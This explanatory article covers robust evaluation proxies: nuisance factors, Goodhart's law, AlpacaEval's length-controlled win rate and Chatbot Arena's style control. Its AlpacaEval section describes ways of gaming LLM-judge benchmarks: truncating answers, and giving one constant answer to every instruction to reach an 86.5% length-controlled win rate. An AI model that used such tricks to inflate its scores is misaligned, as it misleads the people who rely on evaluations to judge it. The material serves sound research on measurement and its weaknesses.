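# Robust evaluation proxies: measures that ignore nuisance factors and resist gaming

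## Proxies, nuisance factors and gaming

A proxy is a quantity that people measure in place of a quality they cannot measure directly. Employers judge competence by exam grades. Developers of language models, the programs behind chatbots, estimate a model's capability from its scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. A proxy is robust to the extent that it keeps tracking the quality when irrelevant circumstances change and when interested parties try to raise the number. The formal study of such measures began in psychological testing, with attributes like personality that nobody can verify directly (*Measuring what Matters*, 2025). Much of the vocabulary for judging AI benchmarks comes from that field.

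The target quality is what the evaluator wants to know about, such as how well a model reasons. The proxy for it might be the model's share of correct answers on a set of logic puzzles. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call the target quality a "construct", the psychologists' word for an unobservable trait that a test is meant to measure.

A nuisance factor affects the proxy but is not part of the target quality. The textbook *AI Measurement Science* (Truong and Koyejo, 2025) gives as examples the layout of a question and the position of the correct option in a multiple-choice item. Answer length is also a nuisance factor if it sways a judge who should be assessing the content. The nuisance process is how the factor comes to vary. For option position, it might be test writers' habit of putting the correct answer first too often, which favours any model that tends to choose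 option A.

Whether a factor is a nuisance depends on the quality being measured. Misspelt words are a nuisance in an arithmetic test but essential in a proofreading test. Nuisance factors also differ from random noise, which shrinks as a test gets longer. Truong and Koyejo point out that a benchmark full of items with position bias gives very consistent scores because the bias is consistent, and adding more such items does not reduce it.

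### Insensitivity and discrimination

A proxy is insensitive to a nuisance factor if it stays the same when that factor changes and the target quality does not. Insensitivity is always to a particular factor, and the direct test is to change that factor while holding everything else fixed. In *Counterfactual Marginalisation*, Ibrahim, Warr and colleagues (2026) did this with programs that look for fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays, treating the patient's age and sex as nuisance factors. They used an image generator to make 16 versions of each X-ray, one for every combination of two sexes and eight ages, with the patient's other features held fixed. They then counted how often each program's yes-or-no decision changed. When a program to which they had added no deliberate bias was trained on one collection of X-rays and tested on another, its decision differed from the original on 14.3%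 of the altered images.

An ordinary test would have missed much of this. When Ibrahim and colleagues skewed a program's output for female patients by increasing amounts, its average error on the unaltered images barely changed (0.444, 0.445, 0.443) until the largest skew, when it rose to 0.502. The error of its predictions averaged over the altered versions rose at every step, from 0.501 to 0.677. They concede that the method is only as good as the image generator. If the generator changes signs of disease when it changes the patient's age, the test counts the program's correct response to those signs as an effect of age.

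A measure that ignores nuisance factors is useless unless it also responds to what it is meant to measure. Truong and Koyejo imagine a bathroom scale that reads 70 kg whoever steps on it. Heavy boots and a sloping floor do not affect the reading. Likewise, a benchmark that gave every model 50 points would measure nothing, even though no nuisance factor could change its scores.

The scale lacks discrimination, a proxy's ability to tell better systems from worse ones. Real benchmarks lose it gradually. According to Jiang and colleagues, RealToxicityPrompts, a widely used test of whether models produce abusive text, could no longer separate several versions of GPT by 2023, yet safety researchers kept using it beyond 2024. A proxy can also lack discrimination from the start. *proxymate* (2026), which covers diagnosing proxy estimates, lists a metric's inability to detect small effects as a standard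 difficulty.

A careful evaluator therefore tests both properties together. *WorldOracle* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) evaluates models that predict, as video, what will happen when a robot carries out a given series of movements. One of its scores compares the predicted picture with the real one only in the area that shows the robot's arm and the object it handles. Duan, Chen and colleagues took a clean frame of a robot picking fruit, which scores 100, and blurred that area by increasing amounts. The score fell to 81.2, then 61.5, then 43.7. Applying the heaviest blur to the background alone left the score at 100, but this was bound to happen because background pixels never enter the calculation. The drop when the arm and object were blurred is therefore more informative. The demonstration uses only two frames, and the second, of a robot pouring water, showed the same pattern.

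### Checking a proxy against something better

A validation target is a more trusted or more expensive measure against which an evaluator checks a proxy. For an automatic test of computer code, it might be the verdict of expert programmers who read the same code. Duan and colleagues showed 119 participants pairs of predicted videos beside the real recording and asked them to pick the better prediction. Their choices agreed with the four WorldOracle scores between 88.1% and 93.2% of the time. Truong and Koyejo note that any such check is somewhat circular. An evaluator with a perfect measure of the quality would not need the proxy, so the validation target is usually just another proxy that people trust more.

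Often the evaluator cares less about the scores than about the order in which they put the systems. Rank correlation measures how well two orderings of the same systems agree, from 1 for identical orders to −1 for exactly reversed ones. Spearman's rho takes the difference d between each system's two ranks, squares the differences and adds them up. For n systems without ties,

rho = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1)).

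Kendall's tau compares two orderings of the same items. It is the number of pairs that appear in the same order in both, minus the number that appear in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs.

Suppose experts rank four models, from best to worst, as W, X, Y, Z, and a benchmark produces one of the orders below. The four models form six pairs.

| Benchmark's order | Sum of d² | Spearman's rho | Pairs in agreement | Kendall's tau |
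|---|---|---|---|---|
| W, X, Y, Z | 0 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| X, W, Y, Z | 2 | 0.8 | 5 | 0.67 |
| Z, W, X, Y | 12 | −0.2 | 3 | 0 |
| Z, Y, X, W | 20 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

The benchmark in the second row ranks the wrong model first, despite a rho of 0.8. Swapping the two worst models instead would also give 0.8, but that wouldn't matter to a buyer who wants only the best model. Four models can be ordered in 24 ways, four of which give a rho of 0.8 or more, so a benchmark that ordered them at random would do that well one time in six. (The benchmark that gives every model 50 points produces no order, so its rank correlation is undefined.) Most articles on benchmarks don't report such uncertainty. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a review of 445 articles in which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

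Rank correlation can also show how steady a single proxy is. *fNIRSAtlas* (2026), a benchmark for models that classify brain signals, redraws its test data 9,999 times, ranks the models again each time and averages the correlation with the original ranking. An evaluator who plans to publish a ranking has to test the ranking itself, because average scores can conceal changes in it. When Duan and colleagues compressed their images or changed the contrast and brightness, their score for physical outcomes moved by at most 1.9 points on average, but the new rankings of the seven models correlated with the original at only 0.75 to 0.89, presumably because some models had similar scores.

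### A worked example

Let a score be made up as follows:

score = Q + 0.5N + 0.5M

Q is the target quality, N is a nuisance factor the evaluator knows about, and M is another feature of a model's answers that a developer can change at will. The evaluator sees the score and can measure N but cannot measure Q.

| | Q | N | M | Score | Score with N removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 7 |
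| Model B | 5 | 8 | 0 | 9 | 5 |
| Model B after raising M | 5 | 8 | 6 | 12 | 8 |

Model A is better than model B, but B leads 9 to 8 because of its higher N. Subtracting 0.5N from each score corrects this, and A leads 7 to 5. B's developer then raises M from 0 to 6, which puts B ahead 8 to 7 without changing its quality. Any M above 4 would have been enough. The corrected score still doesn't depend on N, but it depends on M, as the original score did, and M became the obvious thing to raise once raising N no longer helped.

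The example assumes the evaluator knows that the weight on N is 0.5. In practice she has to estimate it, and if her estimate is too high, developers can raise their scores by reducing N. If she subtracted N instead of 0.5N, for example, the corrected score would contain −0.5N, and B's developer could gain four points by cutting N from 8 to 0.

### Nuisances that vary and parties that react

Raising M is gaming because it increases the proxy without a matching rise in the target quality. Gaming can be unintentional. For example, a developer who trains a model twenty times and keeps the run with the best benchmark score will tend to keep a lucky run.

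N and M vary for different reasons. Some nuisance processes don't depend on the score. Random variation between training runs, for example, would be the same size if nobody published results, so an evaluator can measure it once and allow for it. But a developer who reads the leaderboard changes what she does next in response to the correction itself. Truong and Koyejo give the example of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores AI companies on what they disclose. They attribute the jump in scores after its first edition to companies learning which indicators counted and writing their disclosures to match. This explanation is hard to prove because companies trying to raise their scores may still disclose real information.

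Goodhart's law, which takes its name from the economist Charles Goodhart, sums the problem up in one sentence, here in the wording that Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, give: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". There is more than one way for this to happen. *Embedded Agency* (2019) takes over a list of four mechanisms from Manheim and Garrabrant:

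- In the regressional form the proxy and the goal correlate imperfectly, so the top scorers owe part of their place to something else, as when a basketball team drafts players on height alone.
- In the extremal form, hard selection reaches cases so unusual that the old correlation no longer holds there.
- The causal form arises where proxy and goal go together without the one producing the other, so that pushing up the proxy leaves the goal where it was.
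- In the adversarial form somebody manipulates the proxy on purpose.

How much damage selection does depends on how extreme the irrelevant part of the score can get. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) treats a measure as the goal plus a discrepancy, which roughly corresponds to everything except Q in the worked example. If the discrepancy follows a normal distribution, Goodhart's law holds only very weakly. If it follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, huge discrepancies are more common than huge values of the goal. Among the top scorers, a higher score then goes with a lower goal, so maximising the measure does harm. Majka and El-Mhamdi dropped the assumption that goal and discrepancy are independent, and found that with thin tails on both sides the dependence does not change the nature of the effect. Evaluators can learn little about a proxy's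 tails from its record on ordinary systems.

### What not to remove

Removing a factor from a score is safe only if quality does not affect the score through that factor. A confounder influences both the quality and the score, by separate routes. For example, a large training set of text can make a model more capable and also happen to contain the test's questions. A mediator is changed by the quality and in turn changes the score.

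Suppose two coding models each solve four tasks without checking their work, and one more for every round of checks they run. Model C runs three rounds and solves seven tasks, while Model D runs one round and solves five. If an evaluator treats the checks as a nuisance factor and subtracts their effect, both models score four. This adjustment removes a real difference in quality, because checking is a mediator and a large part of what makes C the better programmer.

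Truong and Koyejo describe the back-door criterion, the standard rule for choosing which factors to adjust for. The chosen factors must block every path between cause and effect that contains an arrow into the cause, and none of them may be a consequence of the cause. When quality is the cause and the score is the effect, the second condition excludes every mediator. The adjustment is simple. One works out how the score depends on quality within each level of the confounder, then averages over the levels according to how common they are. It is harder to tell whether a factor is a confounder or a mediator, because the two can leave identical correlations in the data. Telling them apart requires knowledge of how the scores came about, and many real factors are partly both. For example, an answer may be long because it explains more or because it repeats itself.

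### Four questions

*Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) asks anyone who claims to measure a concept inside a language model to name the plausible nuisances and report tests for each, and it counts a pass as necessary evidence rather than proof. The same demand fits proxies in general, as four questions, with answers here for the WorldOracle score that looks only at the robot's arm and the object:

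1. Which nuisance does the evaluator name? The appearance of the background.
2. How does she obtain insensitivity to it? By leaving background pixels out of the calculation.
3. What evidence justifies the choice? The blur test on two frames, and the agreement with human judges.
4. What can still move the score? Changing the brightness by 20% lowers it by 8.0 to 9.5 points. Duan and colleagues count that as a proper response to visible degradation, but for someone who only wants to know whether the robot will drop the fruit, brightness is one more nuisance.

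## Removing answer length from AlpacaEval scores

AlpacaEval is an automatic test of how well chatbots follow instructions. Researchers at Stanford University released it in 2023, and in 2024 they changed its scoring to remove the advantage that models gained by writing long answers. Klu's *What is AlpacaEval?* dates the latest official leaderboard to 27 December 2024, but some researchers still use the test to compare training methods. *SP^2DPO* (2026), for example, uses it both with and without the length correction.

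AlpacaEval has 805 instructions, chosen to resemble what people typed into the online demo of an early chatbot called Alpaca. The model under test and a fixed baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo, each answer every instruction. A judge model, also a version of GPT-4 Turbo, reads both answers in random order and gives the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities, as a percentage, so the baseline scores exactly 50% against itself. A full run takes under three minutes and costs less than ten dollars.

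AlpacaEval's creators knew from the start that the judge favoured long answers, but they did not correct for this because people favoured them too. According to AlpacaEval's documentation, human annotators chose the longer answer 64% of the time when the lengths clearly differed. A rule that always picks the longer answer agreed with the annotators' majority verdict 62.2% of the time, close to the 65.7% for a single human annotator. But the rule was bad at ranking models. Its ranking of nine models had a Spearman correlation of only 0.27 with the human ranking.

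Once developers were competing for places on the leaderboard, they could climb it by making their models' answers longer. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) asked several models to answer as concisely or in as much detail as possible. GPT-4 Turbo won 22.9% of comparisons against its own ordinary answers when it was concise and 64.3% when it was detailed. Claude 2.1 and an older version of GPT-4 had nearly equal win rates under the standard prompt, at 15.7% and 15.8%, but asking Claude for detail raised its rate to 24.4% without any change to the model.

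### The regression

The length-controlled win rate is an estimate of what the win rate would be if the tested model's answers were as long as the baseline's. To get it, Dubois and colleagues fit a formula that predicts the judge's preference on each instruction:

probability of winning = logistic(a + φ × tanh(d / s) + b × γ)

The logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), turns any number z into a probability. Zero becomes 50%, positive numbers become more than 50%, and negative numbers become less than 50%. Here, z is the sum of three terms.

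- The model term, a, is the tested model's general advantage or disadvantage against the baseline.
- The length term starts from d, the length of the tested model's answer minus the length of the baseline's. Dividing by s, the standard deviation of these differences, puts d on a common scale. The function tanh then flattens large values, so that it never goes above 1 or below −1. The coefficient φ is the strength of the judge's reaction to length for this model.
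- In the instruction term, γ stands for how hard the instruction is for the baseline, and b for how much that difficulty matters in this particular match-up. A baseline that is weak at poetry, for instance, loses more often when the instruction asks for a poem.

Dubois and colleagues first estimate γ for each instruction with a joint regression over all the models on the leaderboard, more than 120 of them. They then hold these values fixed and estimate a, φ and b for one model at a time, so a new submission doesn't change the published scores of the other models, as it would if they re-estimated everything each time.

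The correction sets d to zero, which removes the length term, and averages logistic(a + b × γ) over the 805 instructions.

Suppose the model and instruction terms for some instruction add up to −0.4, φ is 1, and the tested model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The length term is then tanh(1), or 0.76, so the sum is 0.36 and the predicted chance of winning is 59%. Without the length term, the sum is −0.4 and the chance is 40%. The table gives the same calculation for other lengths.

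| Length difference, in standard deviations | Length term | Sum | Predicted win rate | After setting length to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.76 | −1.16 | 24% | 40% |
| 0 | 0 | −0.40 | 40% | 40% |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.36 | 59% | 40% |
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.56 | 64% | 40% |

The first standard deviation of extra length adds nineteen points, and the second adds only five. Dubois and colleagues chose tanh for this diminishing effect because they expected a few more paragraphs to hardly affect the judge when an answer is already much longer than the other.

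The formula also keeps two properties of the ordinary win rate. The baseline still scores 50% against itself, and if model A beats model B 70% of the time, B beats A 30% of the time. Dividing scores by length would break both.

### Evidence for the correction

Dubois and colleagues call a score length-gameable if asking a model to write more or less changes the score substantially. They measure this by the standard deviation of the win rate across the concise, standard and detailed prompts, normalised for the size of the win rate. Length control cut this figure from 25% to 10%.

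The normalisation flatters the correction somewhat. Length control raises the scores of most models, and the same number of points is a smaller fraction of a higher score. In plain percentage points the results are uneven:

| Model | Raw, concise to detailed | Change | Length-controlled, concise to detailed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 to 64.3 | 41.4 | 41.9 to 51.6 | 9.7 |
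| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 to 24.6 | 10.9 | 23.0 to 23.2 | 0.2 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 to 23.2 | 13.8 | 21.6 to 33.8 | 12.2 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 to 24.4 | 15.2 | 18.2 to 30.3 | 12.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4 to 12.8 | 5.4 | 15.8 to 22.0 | 6.2 |
| Alpaca 7B | 2.0 to 2.9 | 0.9 | 4.5 to 6.8 | 2.3 |

The scores of GPT-4 Turbo and Mixtral became much harder to change by varying answer length, but the older GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 could still gain about twelve points by writing more. Some of that gain may reflect better answers, since added detail can help, but the experiment had no independent measure of quality to check this.

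To check that the scores still tracked quality, Dubois and colleagues compared the ranking with that of Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two anonymous models' answers. On the 38 models in both rankings, length control raised the Spearman correlation from 0.94 to 0.98. A bootstrap test, which redraws the data many times to see how much the result varies by chance, gave a p-value of 0.07. This is above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the improvement is likely but not established. Dubois and colleagues describe the Arena as a silver standard, since surface features may also sway its voters.

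A correlation over 38 models also includes many easy comparisons between strong and weak models. *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024), by LMSYS, the group behind Chatbot Arena, looked at only 20 top models. On these, the length-controlled score had a correlation of 0.908, slightly below the 0.913 of MT-Bench, an 80-question benchmark. However, the length-controlled score separated 83.2% of model pairs with 95% confidence, while MT-Bench separated only 22.6%. LMSYS was presenting its own rival benchmark, which did better on both measures.

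The correction mostly helped models that write short answers. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers averaged 1,140 characters, rose twenty places on the leaderboard as its win rate went from 15.8% to 30.2%. A model built on the open-weight Mistral, whose answers averaged 2,521 characters, fell eight places. Open models trained on preference judgments lost the most. Dubois and colleagues say this is consistent with such models having exploited the length bias. It is equally consistent with developers having trained on human preferences without ever looking at AlpacaEval, since people also prefer long answers and that training could have made the models wordy.

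### Rival corrections and the truncation test

Users of AlpacaEval had proposed two simpler corrections. The length-normalised win rate divides the raw win rate by a function of the average difference in length between the tested model's answers and the baseline's. The length-balanced win rate averages two win rates, one for instructions where the tested model wrote more than the baseline and one for those where it wrote less.

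| Score | Correlation with Chatbot Arena | Gameability | Points gained by truncation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.94 | 26% | 0.0 |
| Length-controlled | 0.98 | 10% | 8.5 |
| Length-normalised | 0.96 | 15% | 3.6 |
| Length-balanced | 0.95 | 15% | 40.8 |

(Dubois and colleagues give the raw gameability as 25% in their text and 26% in their table.)

The last column comes from an attack they ran on their own score. They cut GPT-4's answers down to a few characters, except for those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The raw win rate of this truncated set was an appropriately low 3.7%, but the simplest form of the length-controlled win rate was 25.9%.

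This happened because short answers and lost comparisons now coincided almost perfectly. The regression could not separate the effect of poor quality from the effect of brevity, and it attributed the losses to the length term. Setting that term to zero removed the losses, so the estimate was based largely on the few good answers.

Their remedy is regularisation, which adds a penalty on large values of φ to the fitting procedure. When the model term and the length term could explain the losses equally well, the fit now attributes most of them to the model term, and only what that term cannot explain to length. This lowered the score to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw figure, and hardly affected honest entries. A heavier penalty would resist the attack better, but it would also shrink φ for ordinary models and let some of the real length bias back in.

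The length-balanced win rate fails this test because it gives the longer and shorter answers equal weight, even when one group is much smaller. Suppose someone games the metric by truncating 780 of 800 answers, winning 2% of those comparisons, and keeping 20 that are longer than the baseline's, winning 90%. The raw win rate is 4.2%, but the balanced win rate is 46%, the average of 2% and 90%.

Length normalisation is simpler than the regression and resisted truncation better. Dubois and colleagues preferred the regression because it did better on the other two measures and its result can still be read as a win rate. That seems a fair choice for a leaderboard whose entrants are mostly honest, but it is less obvious where they might cheat.

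The length correction raised the score of a more drastic form of cheating. Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) found in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* that giving the same answer to every instruction could reach a length-controlled win rate of 86.5%, against 76.9% raw. They attributed the increase to the answer's short length. The correction raises the scores of answers shorter than the baseline's to offset the judge's preference for longer ones, as in the first row of the worked example, which went from 24% to 40%. This assumes that whatever preference remains after removing length reflects quality, but here it came from something else.

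### Longer answers that contain more

The most serious objection to length control is that length may be part of what makes an answer good. Dubois and colleagues treat length as an undesirable mediator. But if a good model writes more because it has more to explain, removing the effect of length also removes some of the model's quality from the score, as subtracting the rounds of checking did with the two coding models.

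In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) divide the quality of an answer into two parts. Desirability covers correctness, consistency and freedom from abuse, and does not depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, which they estimate by its entropy, and it tends to grow with length. They varied one part while trying to hold the other steady, and found that the judge did not simply prefer longer answers. Pasting GPT-4's answer three times over tripled its length without adding information, and the result won fewer than half of its comparisons with the original. Answers that GPT-4 had filled out with broad, unrelated detail also lost, while answers with more relevant detail won more often.

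Twenty-five people who work in technology or research also judged the answers. Three models answered under a concise prompt, a detailed prompt and an "enhanced" prompt that required detail, relevance and logic. The human judges compared each answer with AlpacaEval's usual baseline and, separately, with a GPT-4 answer of similar length.

| Model and prompt | People, usual baseline | Judge, raw | Judge, length-controlled | People, baseline of similar length |
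|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, concise | 10.8 | 16.0 | 35.2 | 29.6 |
| GPT-4, detailed | 61.6 | 65.8 | 54.1 | 56.0 |
| GPT-4, enhanced | 66.7 | 70.2 | 49.4 | 58.9 |
| Llama 3 70B, concise | 5.7 | 11.1 | 25.7 | 7.2 |
| Llama 3 70B, detailed | 46.1 | 50.8 | 38.6 | 42.0 |
| Llama 3 70B, enhanced | 53.5 | 56.5 | 42.6 | 51.6 |
| Qwen1.5 72B, concise | 9.2 | 13.2 | 31.0 | 8.6 |
| Qwen1.5 72B, detailed | 45.5 | 42.7 | 38.5 | 40.0 |
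| Qwen1.5 72B, enhanced | 46.6 | 48.9 | 40.6 | 43.2 |

With the usual baseline, the raw win rate was closer to the human win rate than the length-controlled rate was in all nine cases. On average, the raw rate differed from the human rate by 3.9 points and the length-controlled rate by 13.6. Hu and colleagues conclude that length control is unreliable, because length affects what people prefer and adjusting the scores afterward cannot undo that.

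Dubois and colleagues describe a limitation that answers this. The length-controlled win rate rests on the assumption that the evaluator wants to compare the two models as if their answers were equally long. It isn't meant to predict how people would judge the answers as they stand, so one would expect a large gap between the win rate and people's judgments when the lengths differ a lot.

The last column of the table allows a rough test of this defence, since there people did compare answers of similar length. The length-controlled rate is closer to these figures, differing by 8.3 points on average. On detailed answers it is never more than 3.4 points off. On concise answers from Llama 3 and Qwen1.5 it is far too high, at 25.7% and 31.0%, compared with 7.2% and 8.6% from people. The comparison is imperfect, because the regression estimates the result if the tested model wrote at the baseline's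 length, while the experiment shortened the baseline's answers to match the tested model's. Even so, the correction seems to overrate concise answers from weaker models.

The correction also works poorly for very long answers. Hu and colleagues had GPT-4 write answers within fixed word ranges, and its length-controlled win rate rose from 43.8% for answers under 200 words to 54.3% for answers of 600 to 800. Between 800 and 1,000 words it dropped to 36.2%, while the raw rate fell only from 71.2% to 67.0%. Padding may explain some of the drop. But the baseline's answers average about 364 words, so in the longest range almost no comparison is between answers of similar length, and tanh is close to its maximum on nearly every instruction. A length term that hardly varies is difficult to separate from the model term, so the estimate depends more on the shape of the formula than on the judge's choices.

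This is consistent with the length-controlled score's better correlation with Chatbot Arena. Some of the difference in length between models comes from training and has little to do with ability, so removing the effect of length improves the ranking. But when a single model is told to be brief, it leaves things out, and people rate its answers lower. The length-controlled score is therefore more reliable for choosing between models than for choosing between prompts.

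Hu and colleagues propose replacing the regression with baseline answers matched for length. They prepared five sets of GPT-4 answers, in steps of 200 words, and compared each tested answer with the set that matched its length. The judge's results were then within 1.2 points of people's in all nine cases. This method avoids estimating a comparison that nobody made, but it needs five sets of baseline answers instead of one. They also concede that forcing an answer to a set length may change its quality.

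### Length corrections after AlpacaEval

Evaluators in 2026 still correct for length, often more crudely. HealthBench Professional, an OpenAI benchmark of 525 clinicians' queries that a judge model marks against doctors' checklists, charges a fixed price per character. The *KMed-31B Technical Report*, on a medical language model, gives the rule:

adjusted score = s − c × (length − 2,000)

Here s is the share of the marks earned, the length is in characters, and c is 0.0000294, so every 1,000 characters beyond 2,000 lowers the score by 2.94 points out of 100. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) applies the same rule to another set of questions, HealthBench Hard, but subtracts 7.84 points per 1,000 characters. After this adjustment, KMed-31B scores 25.3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scores 41.2. KMed's answers average about 4,100 characters and GPT-5.6 Sol's about 1,700, which implies unadjusted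 scores of roughly 42 and 39. The choice of c therefore determines which model ranks first. *InclusionMed* (2026), a collection of medical benchmarks, also reports the adjusted score for HealthBench Professional because length can influence automatic marking.

A published length penalty is easy to understand and easy to optimize for. *MDIA* (2026) instructed its diagnostic system, made of several cooperating language models, to aim for 2,000 to 3,000 characters and to cut filler but never doses, thresholds or warning signs. The average answer shrank from 4,383 to 2,789 characters, and the score went up. If the answers kept their content, the penalty worked as intended. But the shorter length would have added 4.7 points even with no change in the marks for content, so the higher score alone does not prove that the answers improved. *MDIA* also reports evidence for the information objection.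 Answers under 2,000 characters scored worst because they left out items on the checklist.

Other researchers use length control to test particular claims. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) checked AlpacaEval comparisons with a regression like the one above, and separately by keeping only the prompts where the model's answer was within 25% of the baseline's length. Surprisingly, a smaller Qwen3 model beat a larger one. The raw result would have been easy to dismiss because the smaller model wrote longer answers, but it held under both checks with all three judge models.

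The extent of length bias in current judges is less clear. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judge models on MT-Bench and found correlations below 0.011 between the difference in answer length and the verdict. The paper limits this finding to a single set of judging instructions. A correlation also mixes bias with quality, so a judge that favors padding could still show no correlation if the longer answers in the sample were worse. *Judging the Judges* (2026) separated the two by padding answers with filler. Three judges preferred the padded versions, GPT-4o was about neutral and Claude preferred the shorter ones. All the judges chose a complete answer over a shorter, cut-off one at least 88% of the time.

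The length correction therefore has to be fitted to each judge. AlpacaEval's regression estimates φ from the judge's own verdicts, so φ can be negative for a judge that marks long answers down. A fixed penalty per character has the same sign for every judge, so with a judge like Claude it would penalise padding twice.

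## Controlling for style in Chatbot Arena votes

Chatbot Arena ranks language models by the votes of visitors to its website. It began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and has since become a company called Arena. Dubois and colleagues used its rankings to check their length correction for AlpacaEval, but Arena's voters also favour long answers. The site began correcting for this in August 2024.

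In each comparison, called a battle, a visitor asks a question and gets answers from two unnamed models. She votes for one answer or declares a tie, and then the site reveals the models' names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast while the models are anonymous count towards the rankings.

### From votes to scores

A plain average of wins would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that gives each competitor a strength, π:

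probability that A beats B = π(A) / (π(A) + π(B))

Suppose models A, B and C have strengths of 3, 2 and 1. Then A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 67% of the time, and A beats C 75% of the time. The last figure follows from the other two, so voters don't need to compare A and C directly.

The site uses the logarithm of each strength, β, so the formula becomes logistic(β(A) − β(B)), with the same logistic function as in AlpacaEval. A regression finds the values of β that best fit the recorded votes, and the site rescales them to look like chess ratings. On that scale, a 100-point lead means winning 64% of battles, and a 10-point lead means winning 51.4%.

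### Adding style to the regression

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) extended this formula with four features of each answer: its length in tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) and its numbers of headers, bold passages and lists.

probability that A beats B = logistic(β(A) − β(B) + γ1 × length + γ2 × headers + γ3 × bold + γ4 × lists)

Each feature is the difference between the two answers divided by their sum. For length, this is

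(tokens in A − tokens in B) / (tokens in A + tokens in B).

Arena's length feature divides the difference between two answers' token counts by their sum. Ignoring the sign, answers of 500 and 520 tokens give 20/1,020, or about 0.02, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens give 20/60, or about 0.33. AlpacaEval's length term depends only on the difference, so it would be the same for both pairs. Arena's feature is always about 0.33 when one answer is twice as long as the other.

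LMSYS then put the features on a common scale to make their coefficients comparable. The style-controlled score uses β alone, which amounts to predicting a battle between two answers with the same length and formatting. Arena estimates one length coefficient for all models and voters, whereas AlpacaEval estimates a separate one for each tested model.

| Features included | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
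|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | | | |

One unit of extra length raises the chance of winning an otherwise even battle from 50% to 56%, since logistic(0.249) is 0.56. One unit of extra lists raises it to only 51%. The formatting coefficients are much larger when length is left out, presumably because long answers also tend to have more lists and bold text.

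### The rankings of August 2024

Style control changed the overall ranking considerably. Models with similar scores shared a rank, so several were sixth.

| Model | Original rank | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
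| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

On a subset of hard questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from second to a tie for first, and GPT-4o mini fell from fourth to eleventh.

Controlling for formatting helped Claude 3 Opus more than controlling for length, even though length has the larger coefficient. The coefficient measures how much a feature matters in one battle, but the effect on a model's rank also depends on how much its answers differ from its opponents' on that feature. Opus probably used less formatting than most models.

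LMSYS presented the style-controlled ranking as an answer to users who wondered why Claude ranked so low, but did not compare it with any outside measure of quality. The changes in rank are good evidence that style affects the votes, but weaker evidence that the new ranking is closer to the models' real abilities.

### Emoji and tone

In April 2025, Chen, Chiang and colleagues, in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, added emoji count and the tone of the answers to the regression. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash labeled the chatbot's tone in each conversation on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. They also ran the regression with emoji and tone alone.

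| Feature | Coefficient, all features | Coefficient, emoji and tone only |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.2381 | |
| Headers | 0.0290 | |
| Lists | 0.0201 | |
| Bold | 0.0135 | |
| Emoji | −0.0039 | −0.0048 |
| Very negative tone | −0.0034 | 0.0008 |
| Negative tone | −0.0428 | −0.0516 |
| Neutral tone | −0.0258 | −0.0463 |
| Positive tone | 0.0146 | 0.0262 |
| Very positive tone | 0.0285 | 0.0419 |

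Length still had more than five times the effect of any other factor. Friendly answers had an advantage, but emoji made almost no difference once the regression included tone. Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, and Claude 3.7 rose.

Chen and colleagues also counted how often answers in each tone beat answers in the others. Very positive answers won 64% of battles against neutral ones and 78% against negative ones. Surprisingly, very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time. Chen and colleagues suggest this comes from users who ask the chatbot to insult them for fun. These win rates do not control for differences in the models' ability, so some of the advantage of cheerful answers may come from better models being more cheerful.

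### What the site corrects for in 2026

Style control appears to be the default for ordinary chat. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* announced in August 2025 that the search leaderboard would default to the plain Bradley–Terry model, because style affects votes on search answers differently. Arena would have had little reason to make this exception if the plain model were already the default elsewhere.

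Arena's public dataset of past rankings includes versions with and without style control for text, vision, search and documents, but only one version for web development, images and video. The *FAQ* mentions style control but doesn't list its features, so it is unclear whether the default now includes emoji and tone, which Chen and colleagues had planned to add to every category.

Arena also corrects for two biases unrelated to style. In March 2026 it began turning a tenth of its ordinary one-model chats into battles. Voters in these battles favoured the answer on the left, and they favoured models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier part of the chat. In May, Arena added a term for each bias to the text, vision, search and document leaderboards. The correction for position is easier to justify than the correction for length, because an answer's position doesn't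 affect its quality.

### When one cause affects both length and quality

LMSYS warns that its analysis is observational, meaning it relies on differences in style that happened to occur. Something the regression leaves out could affect both style and quality. LMSYS's example is step-by-step reasoning, which makes an answer longer and can make it more accurate.

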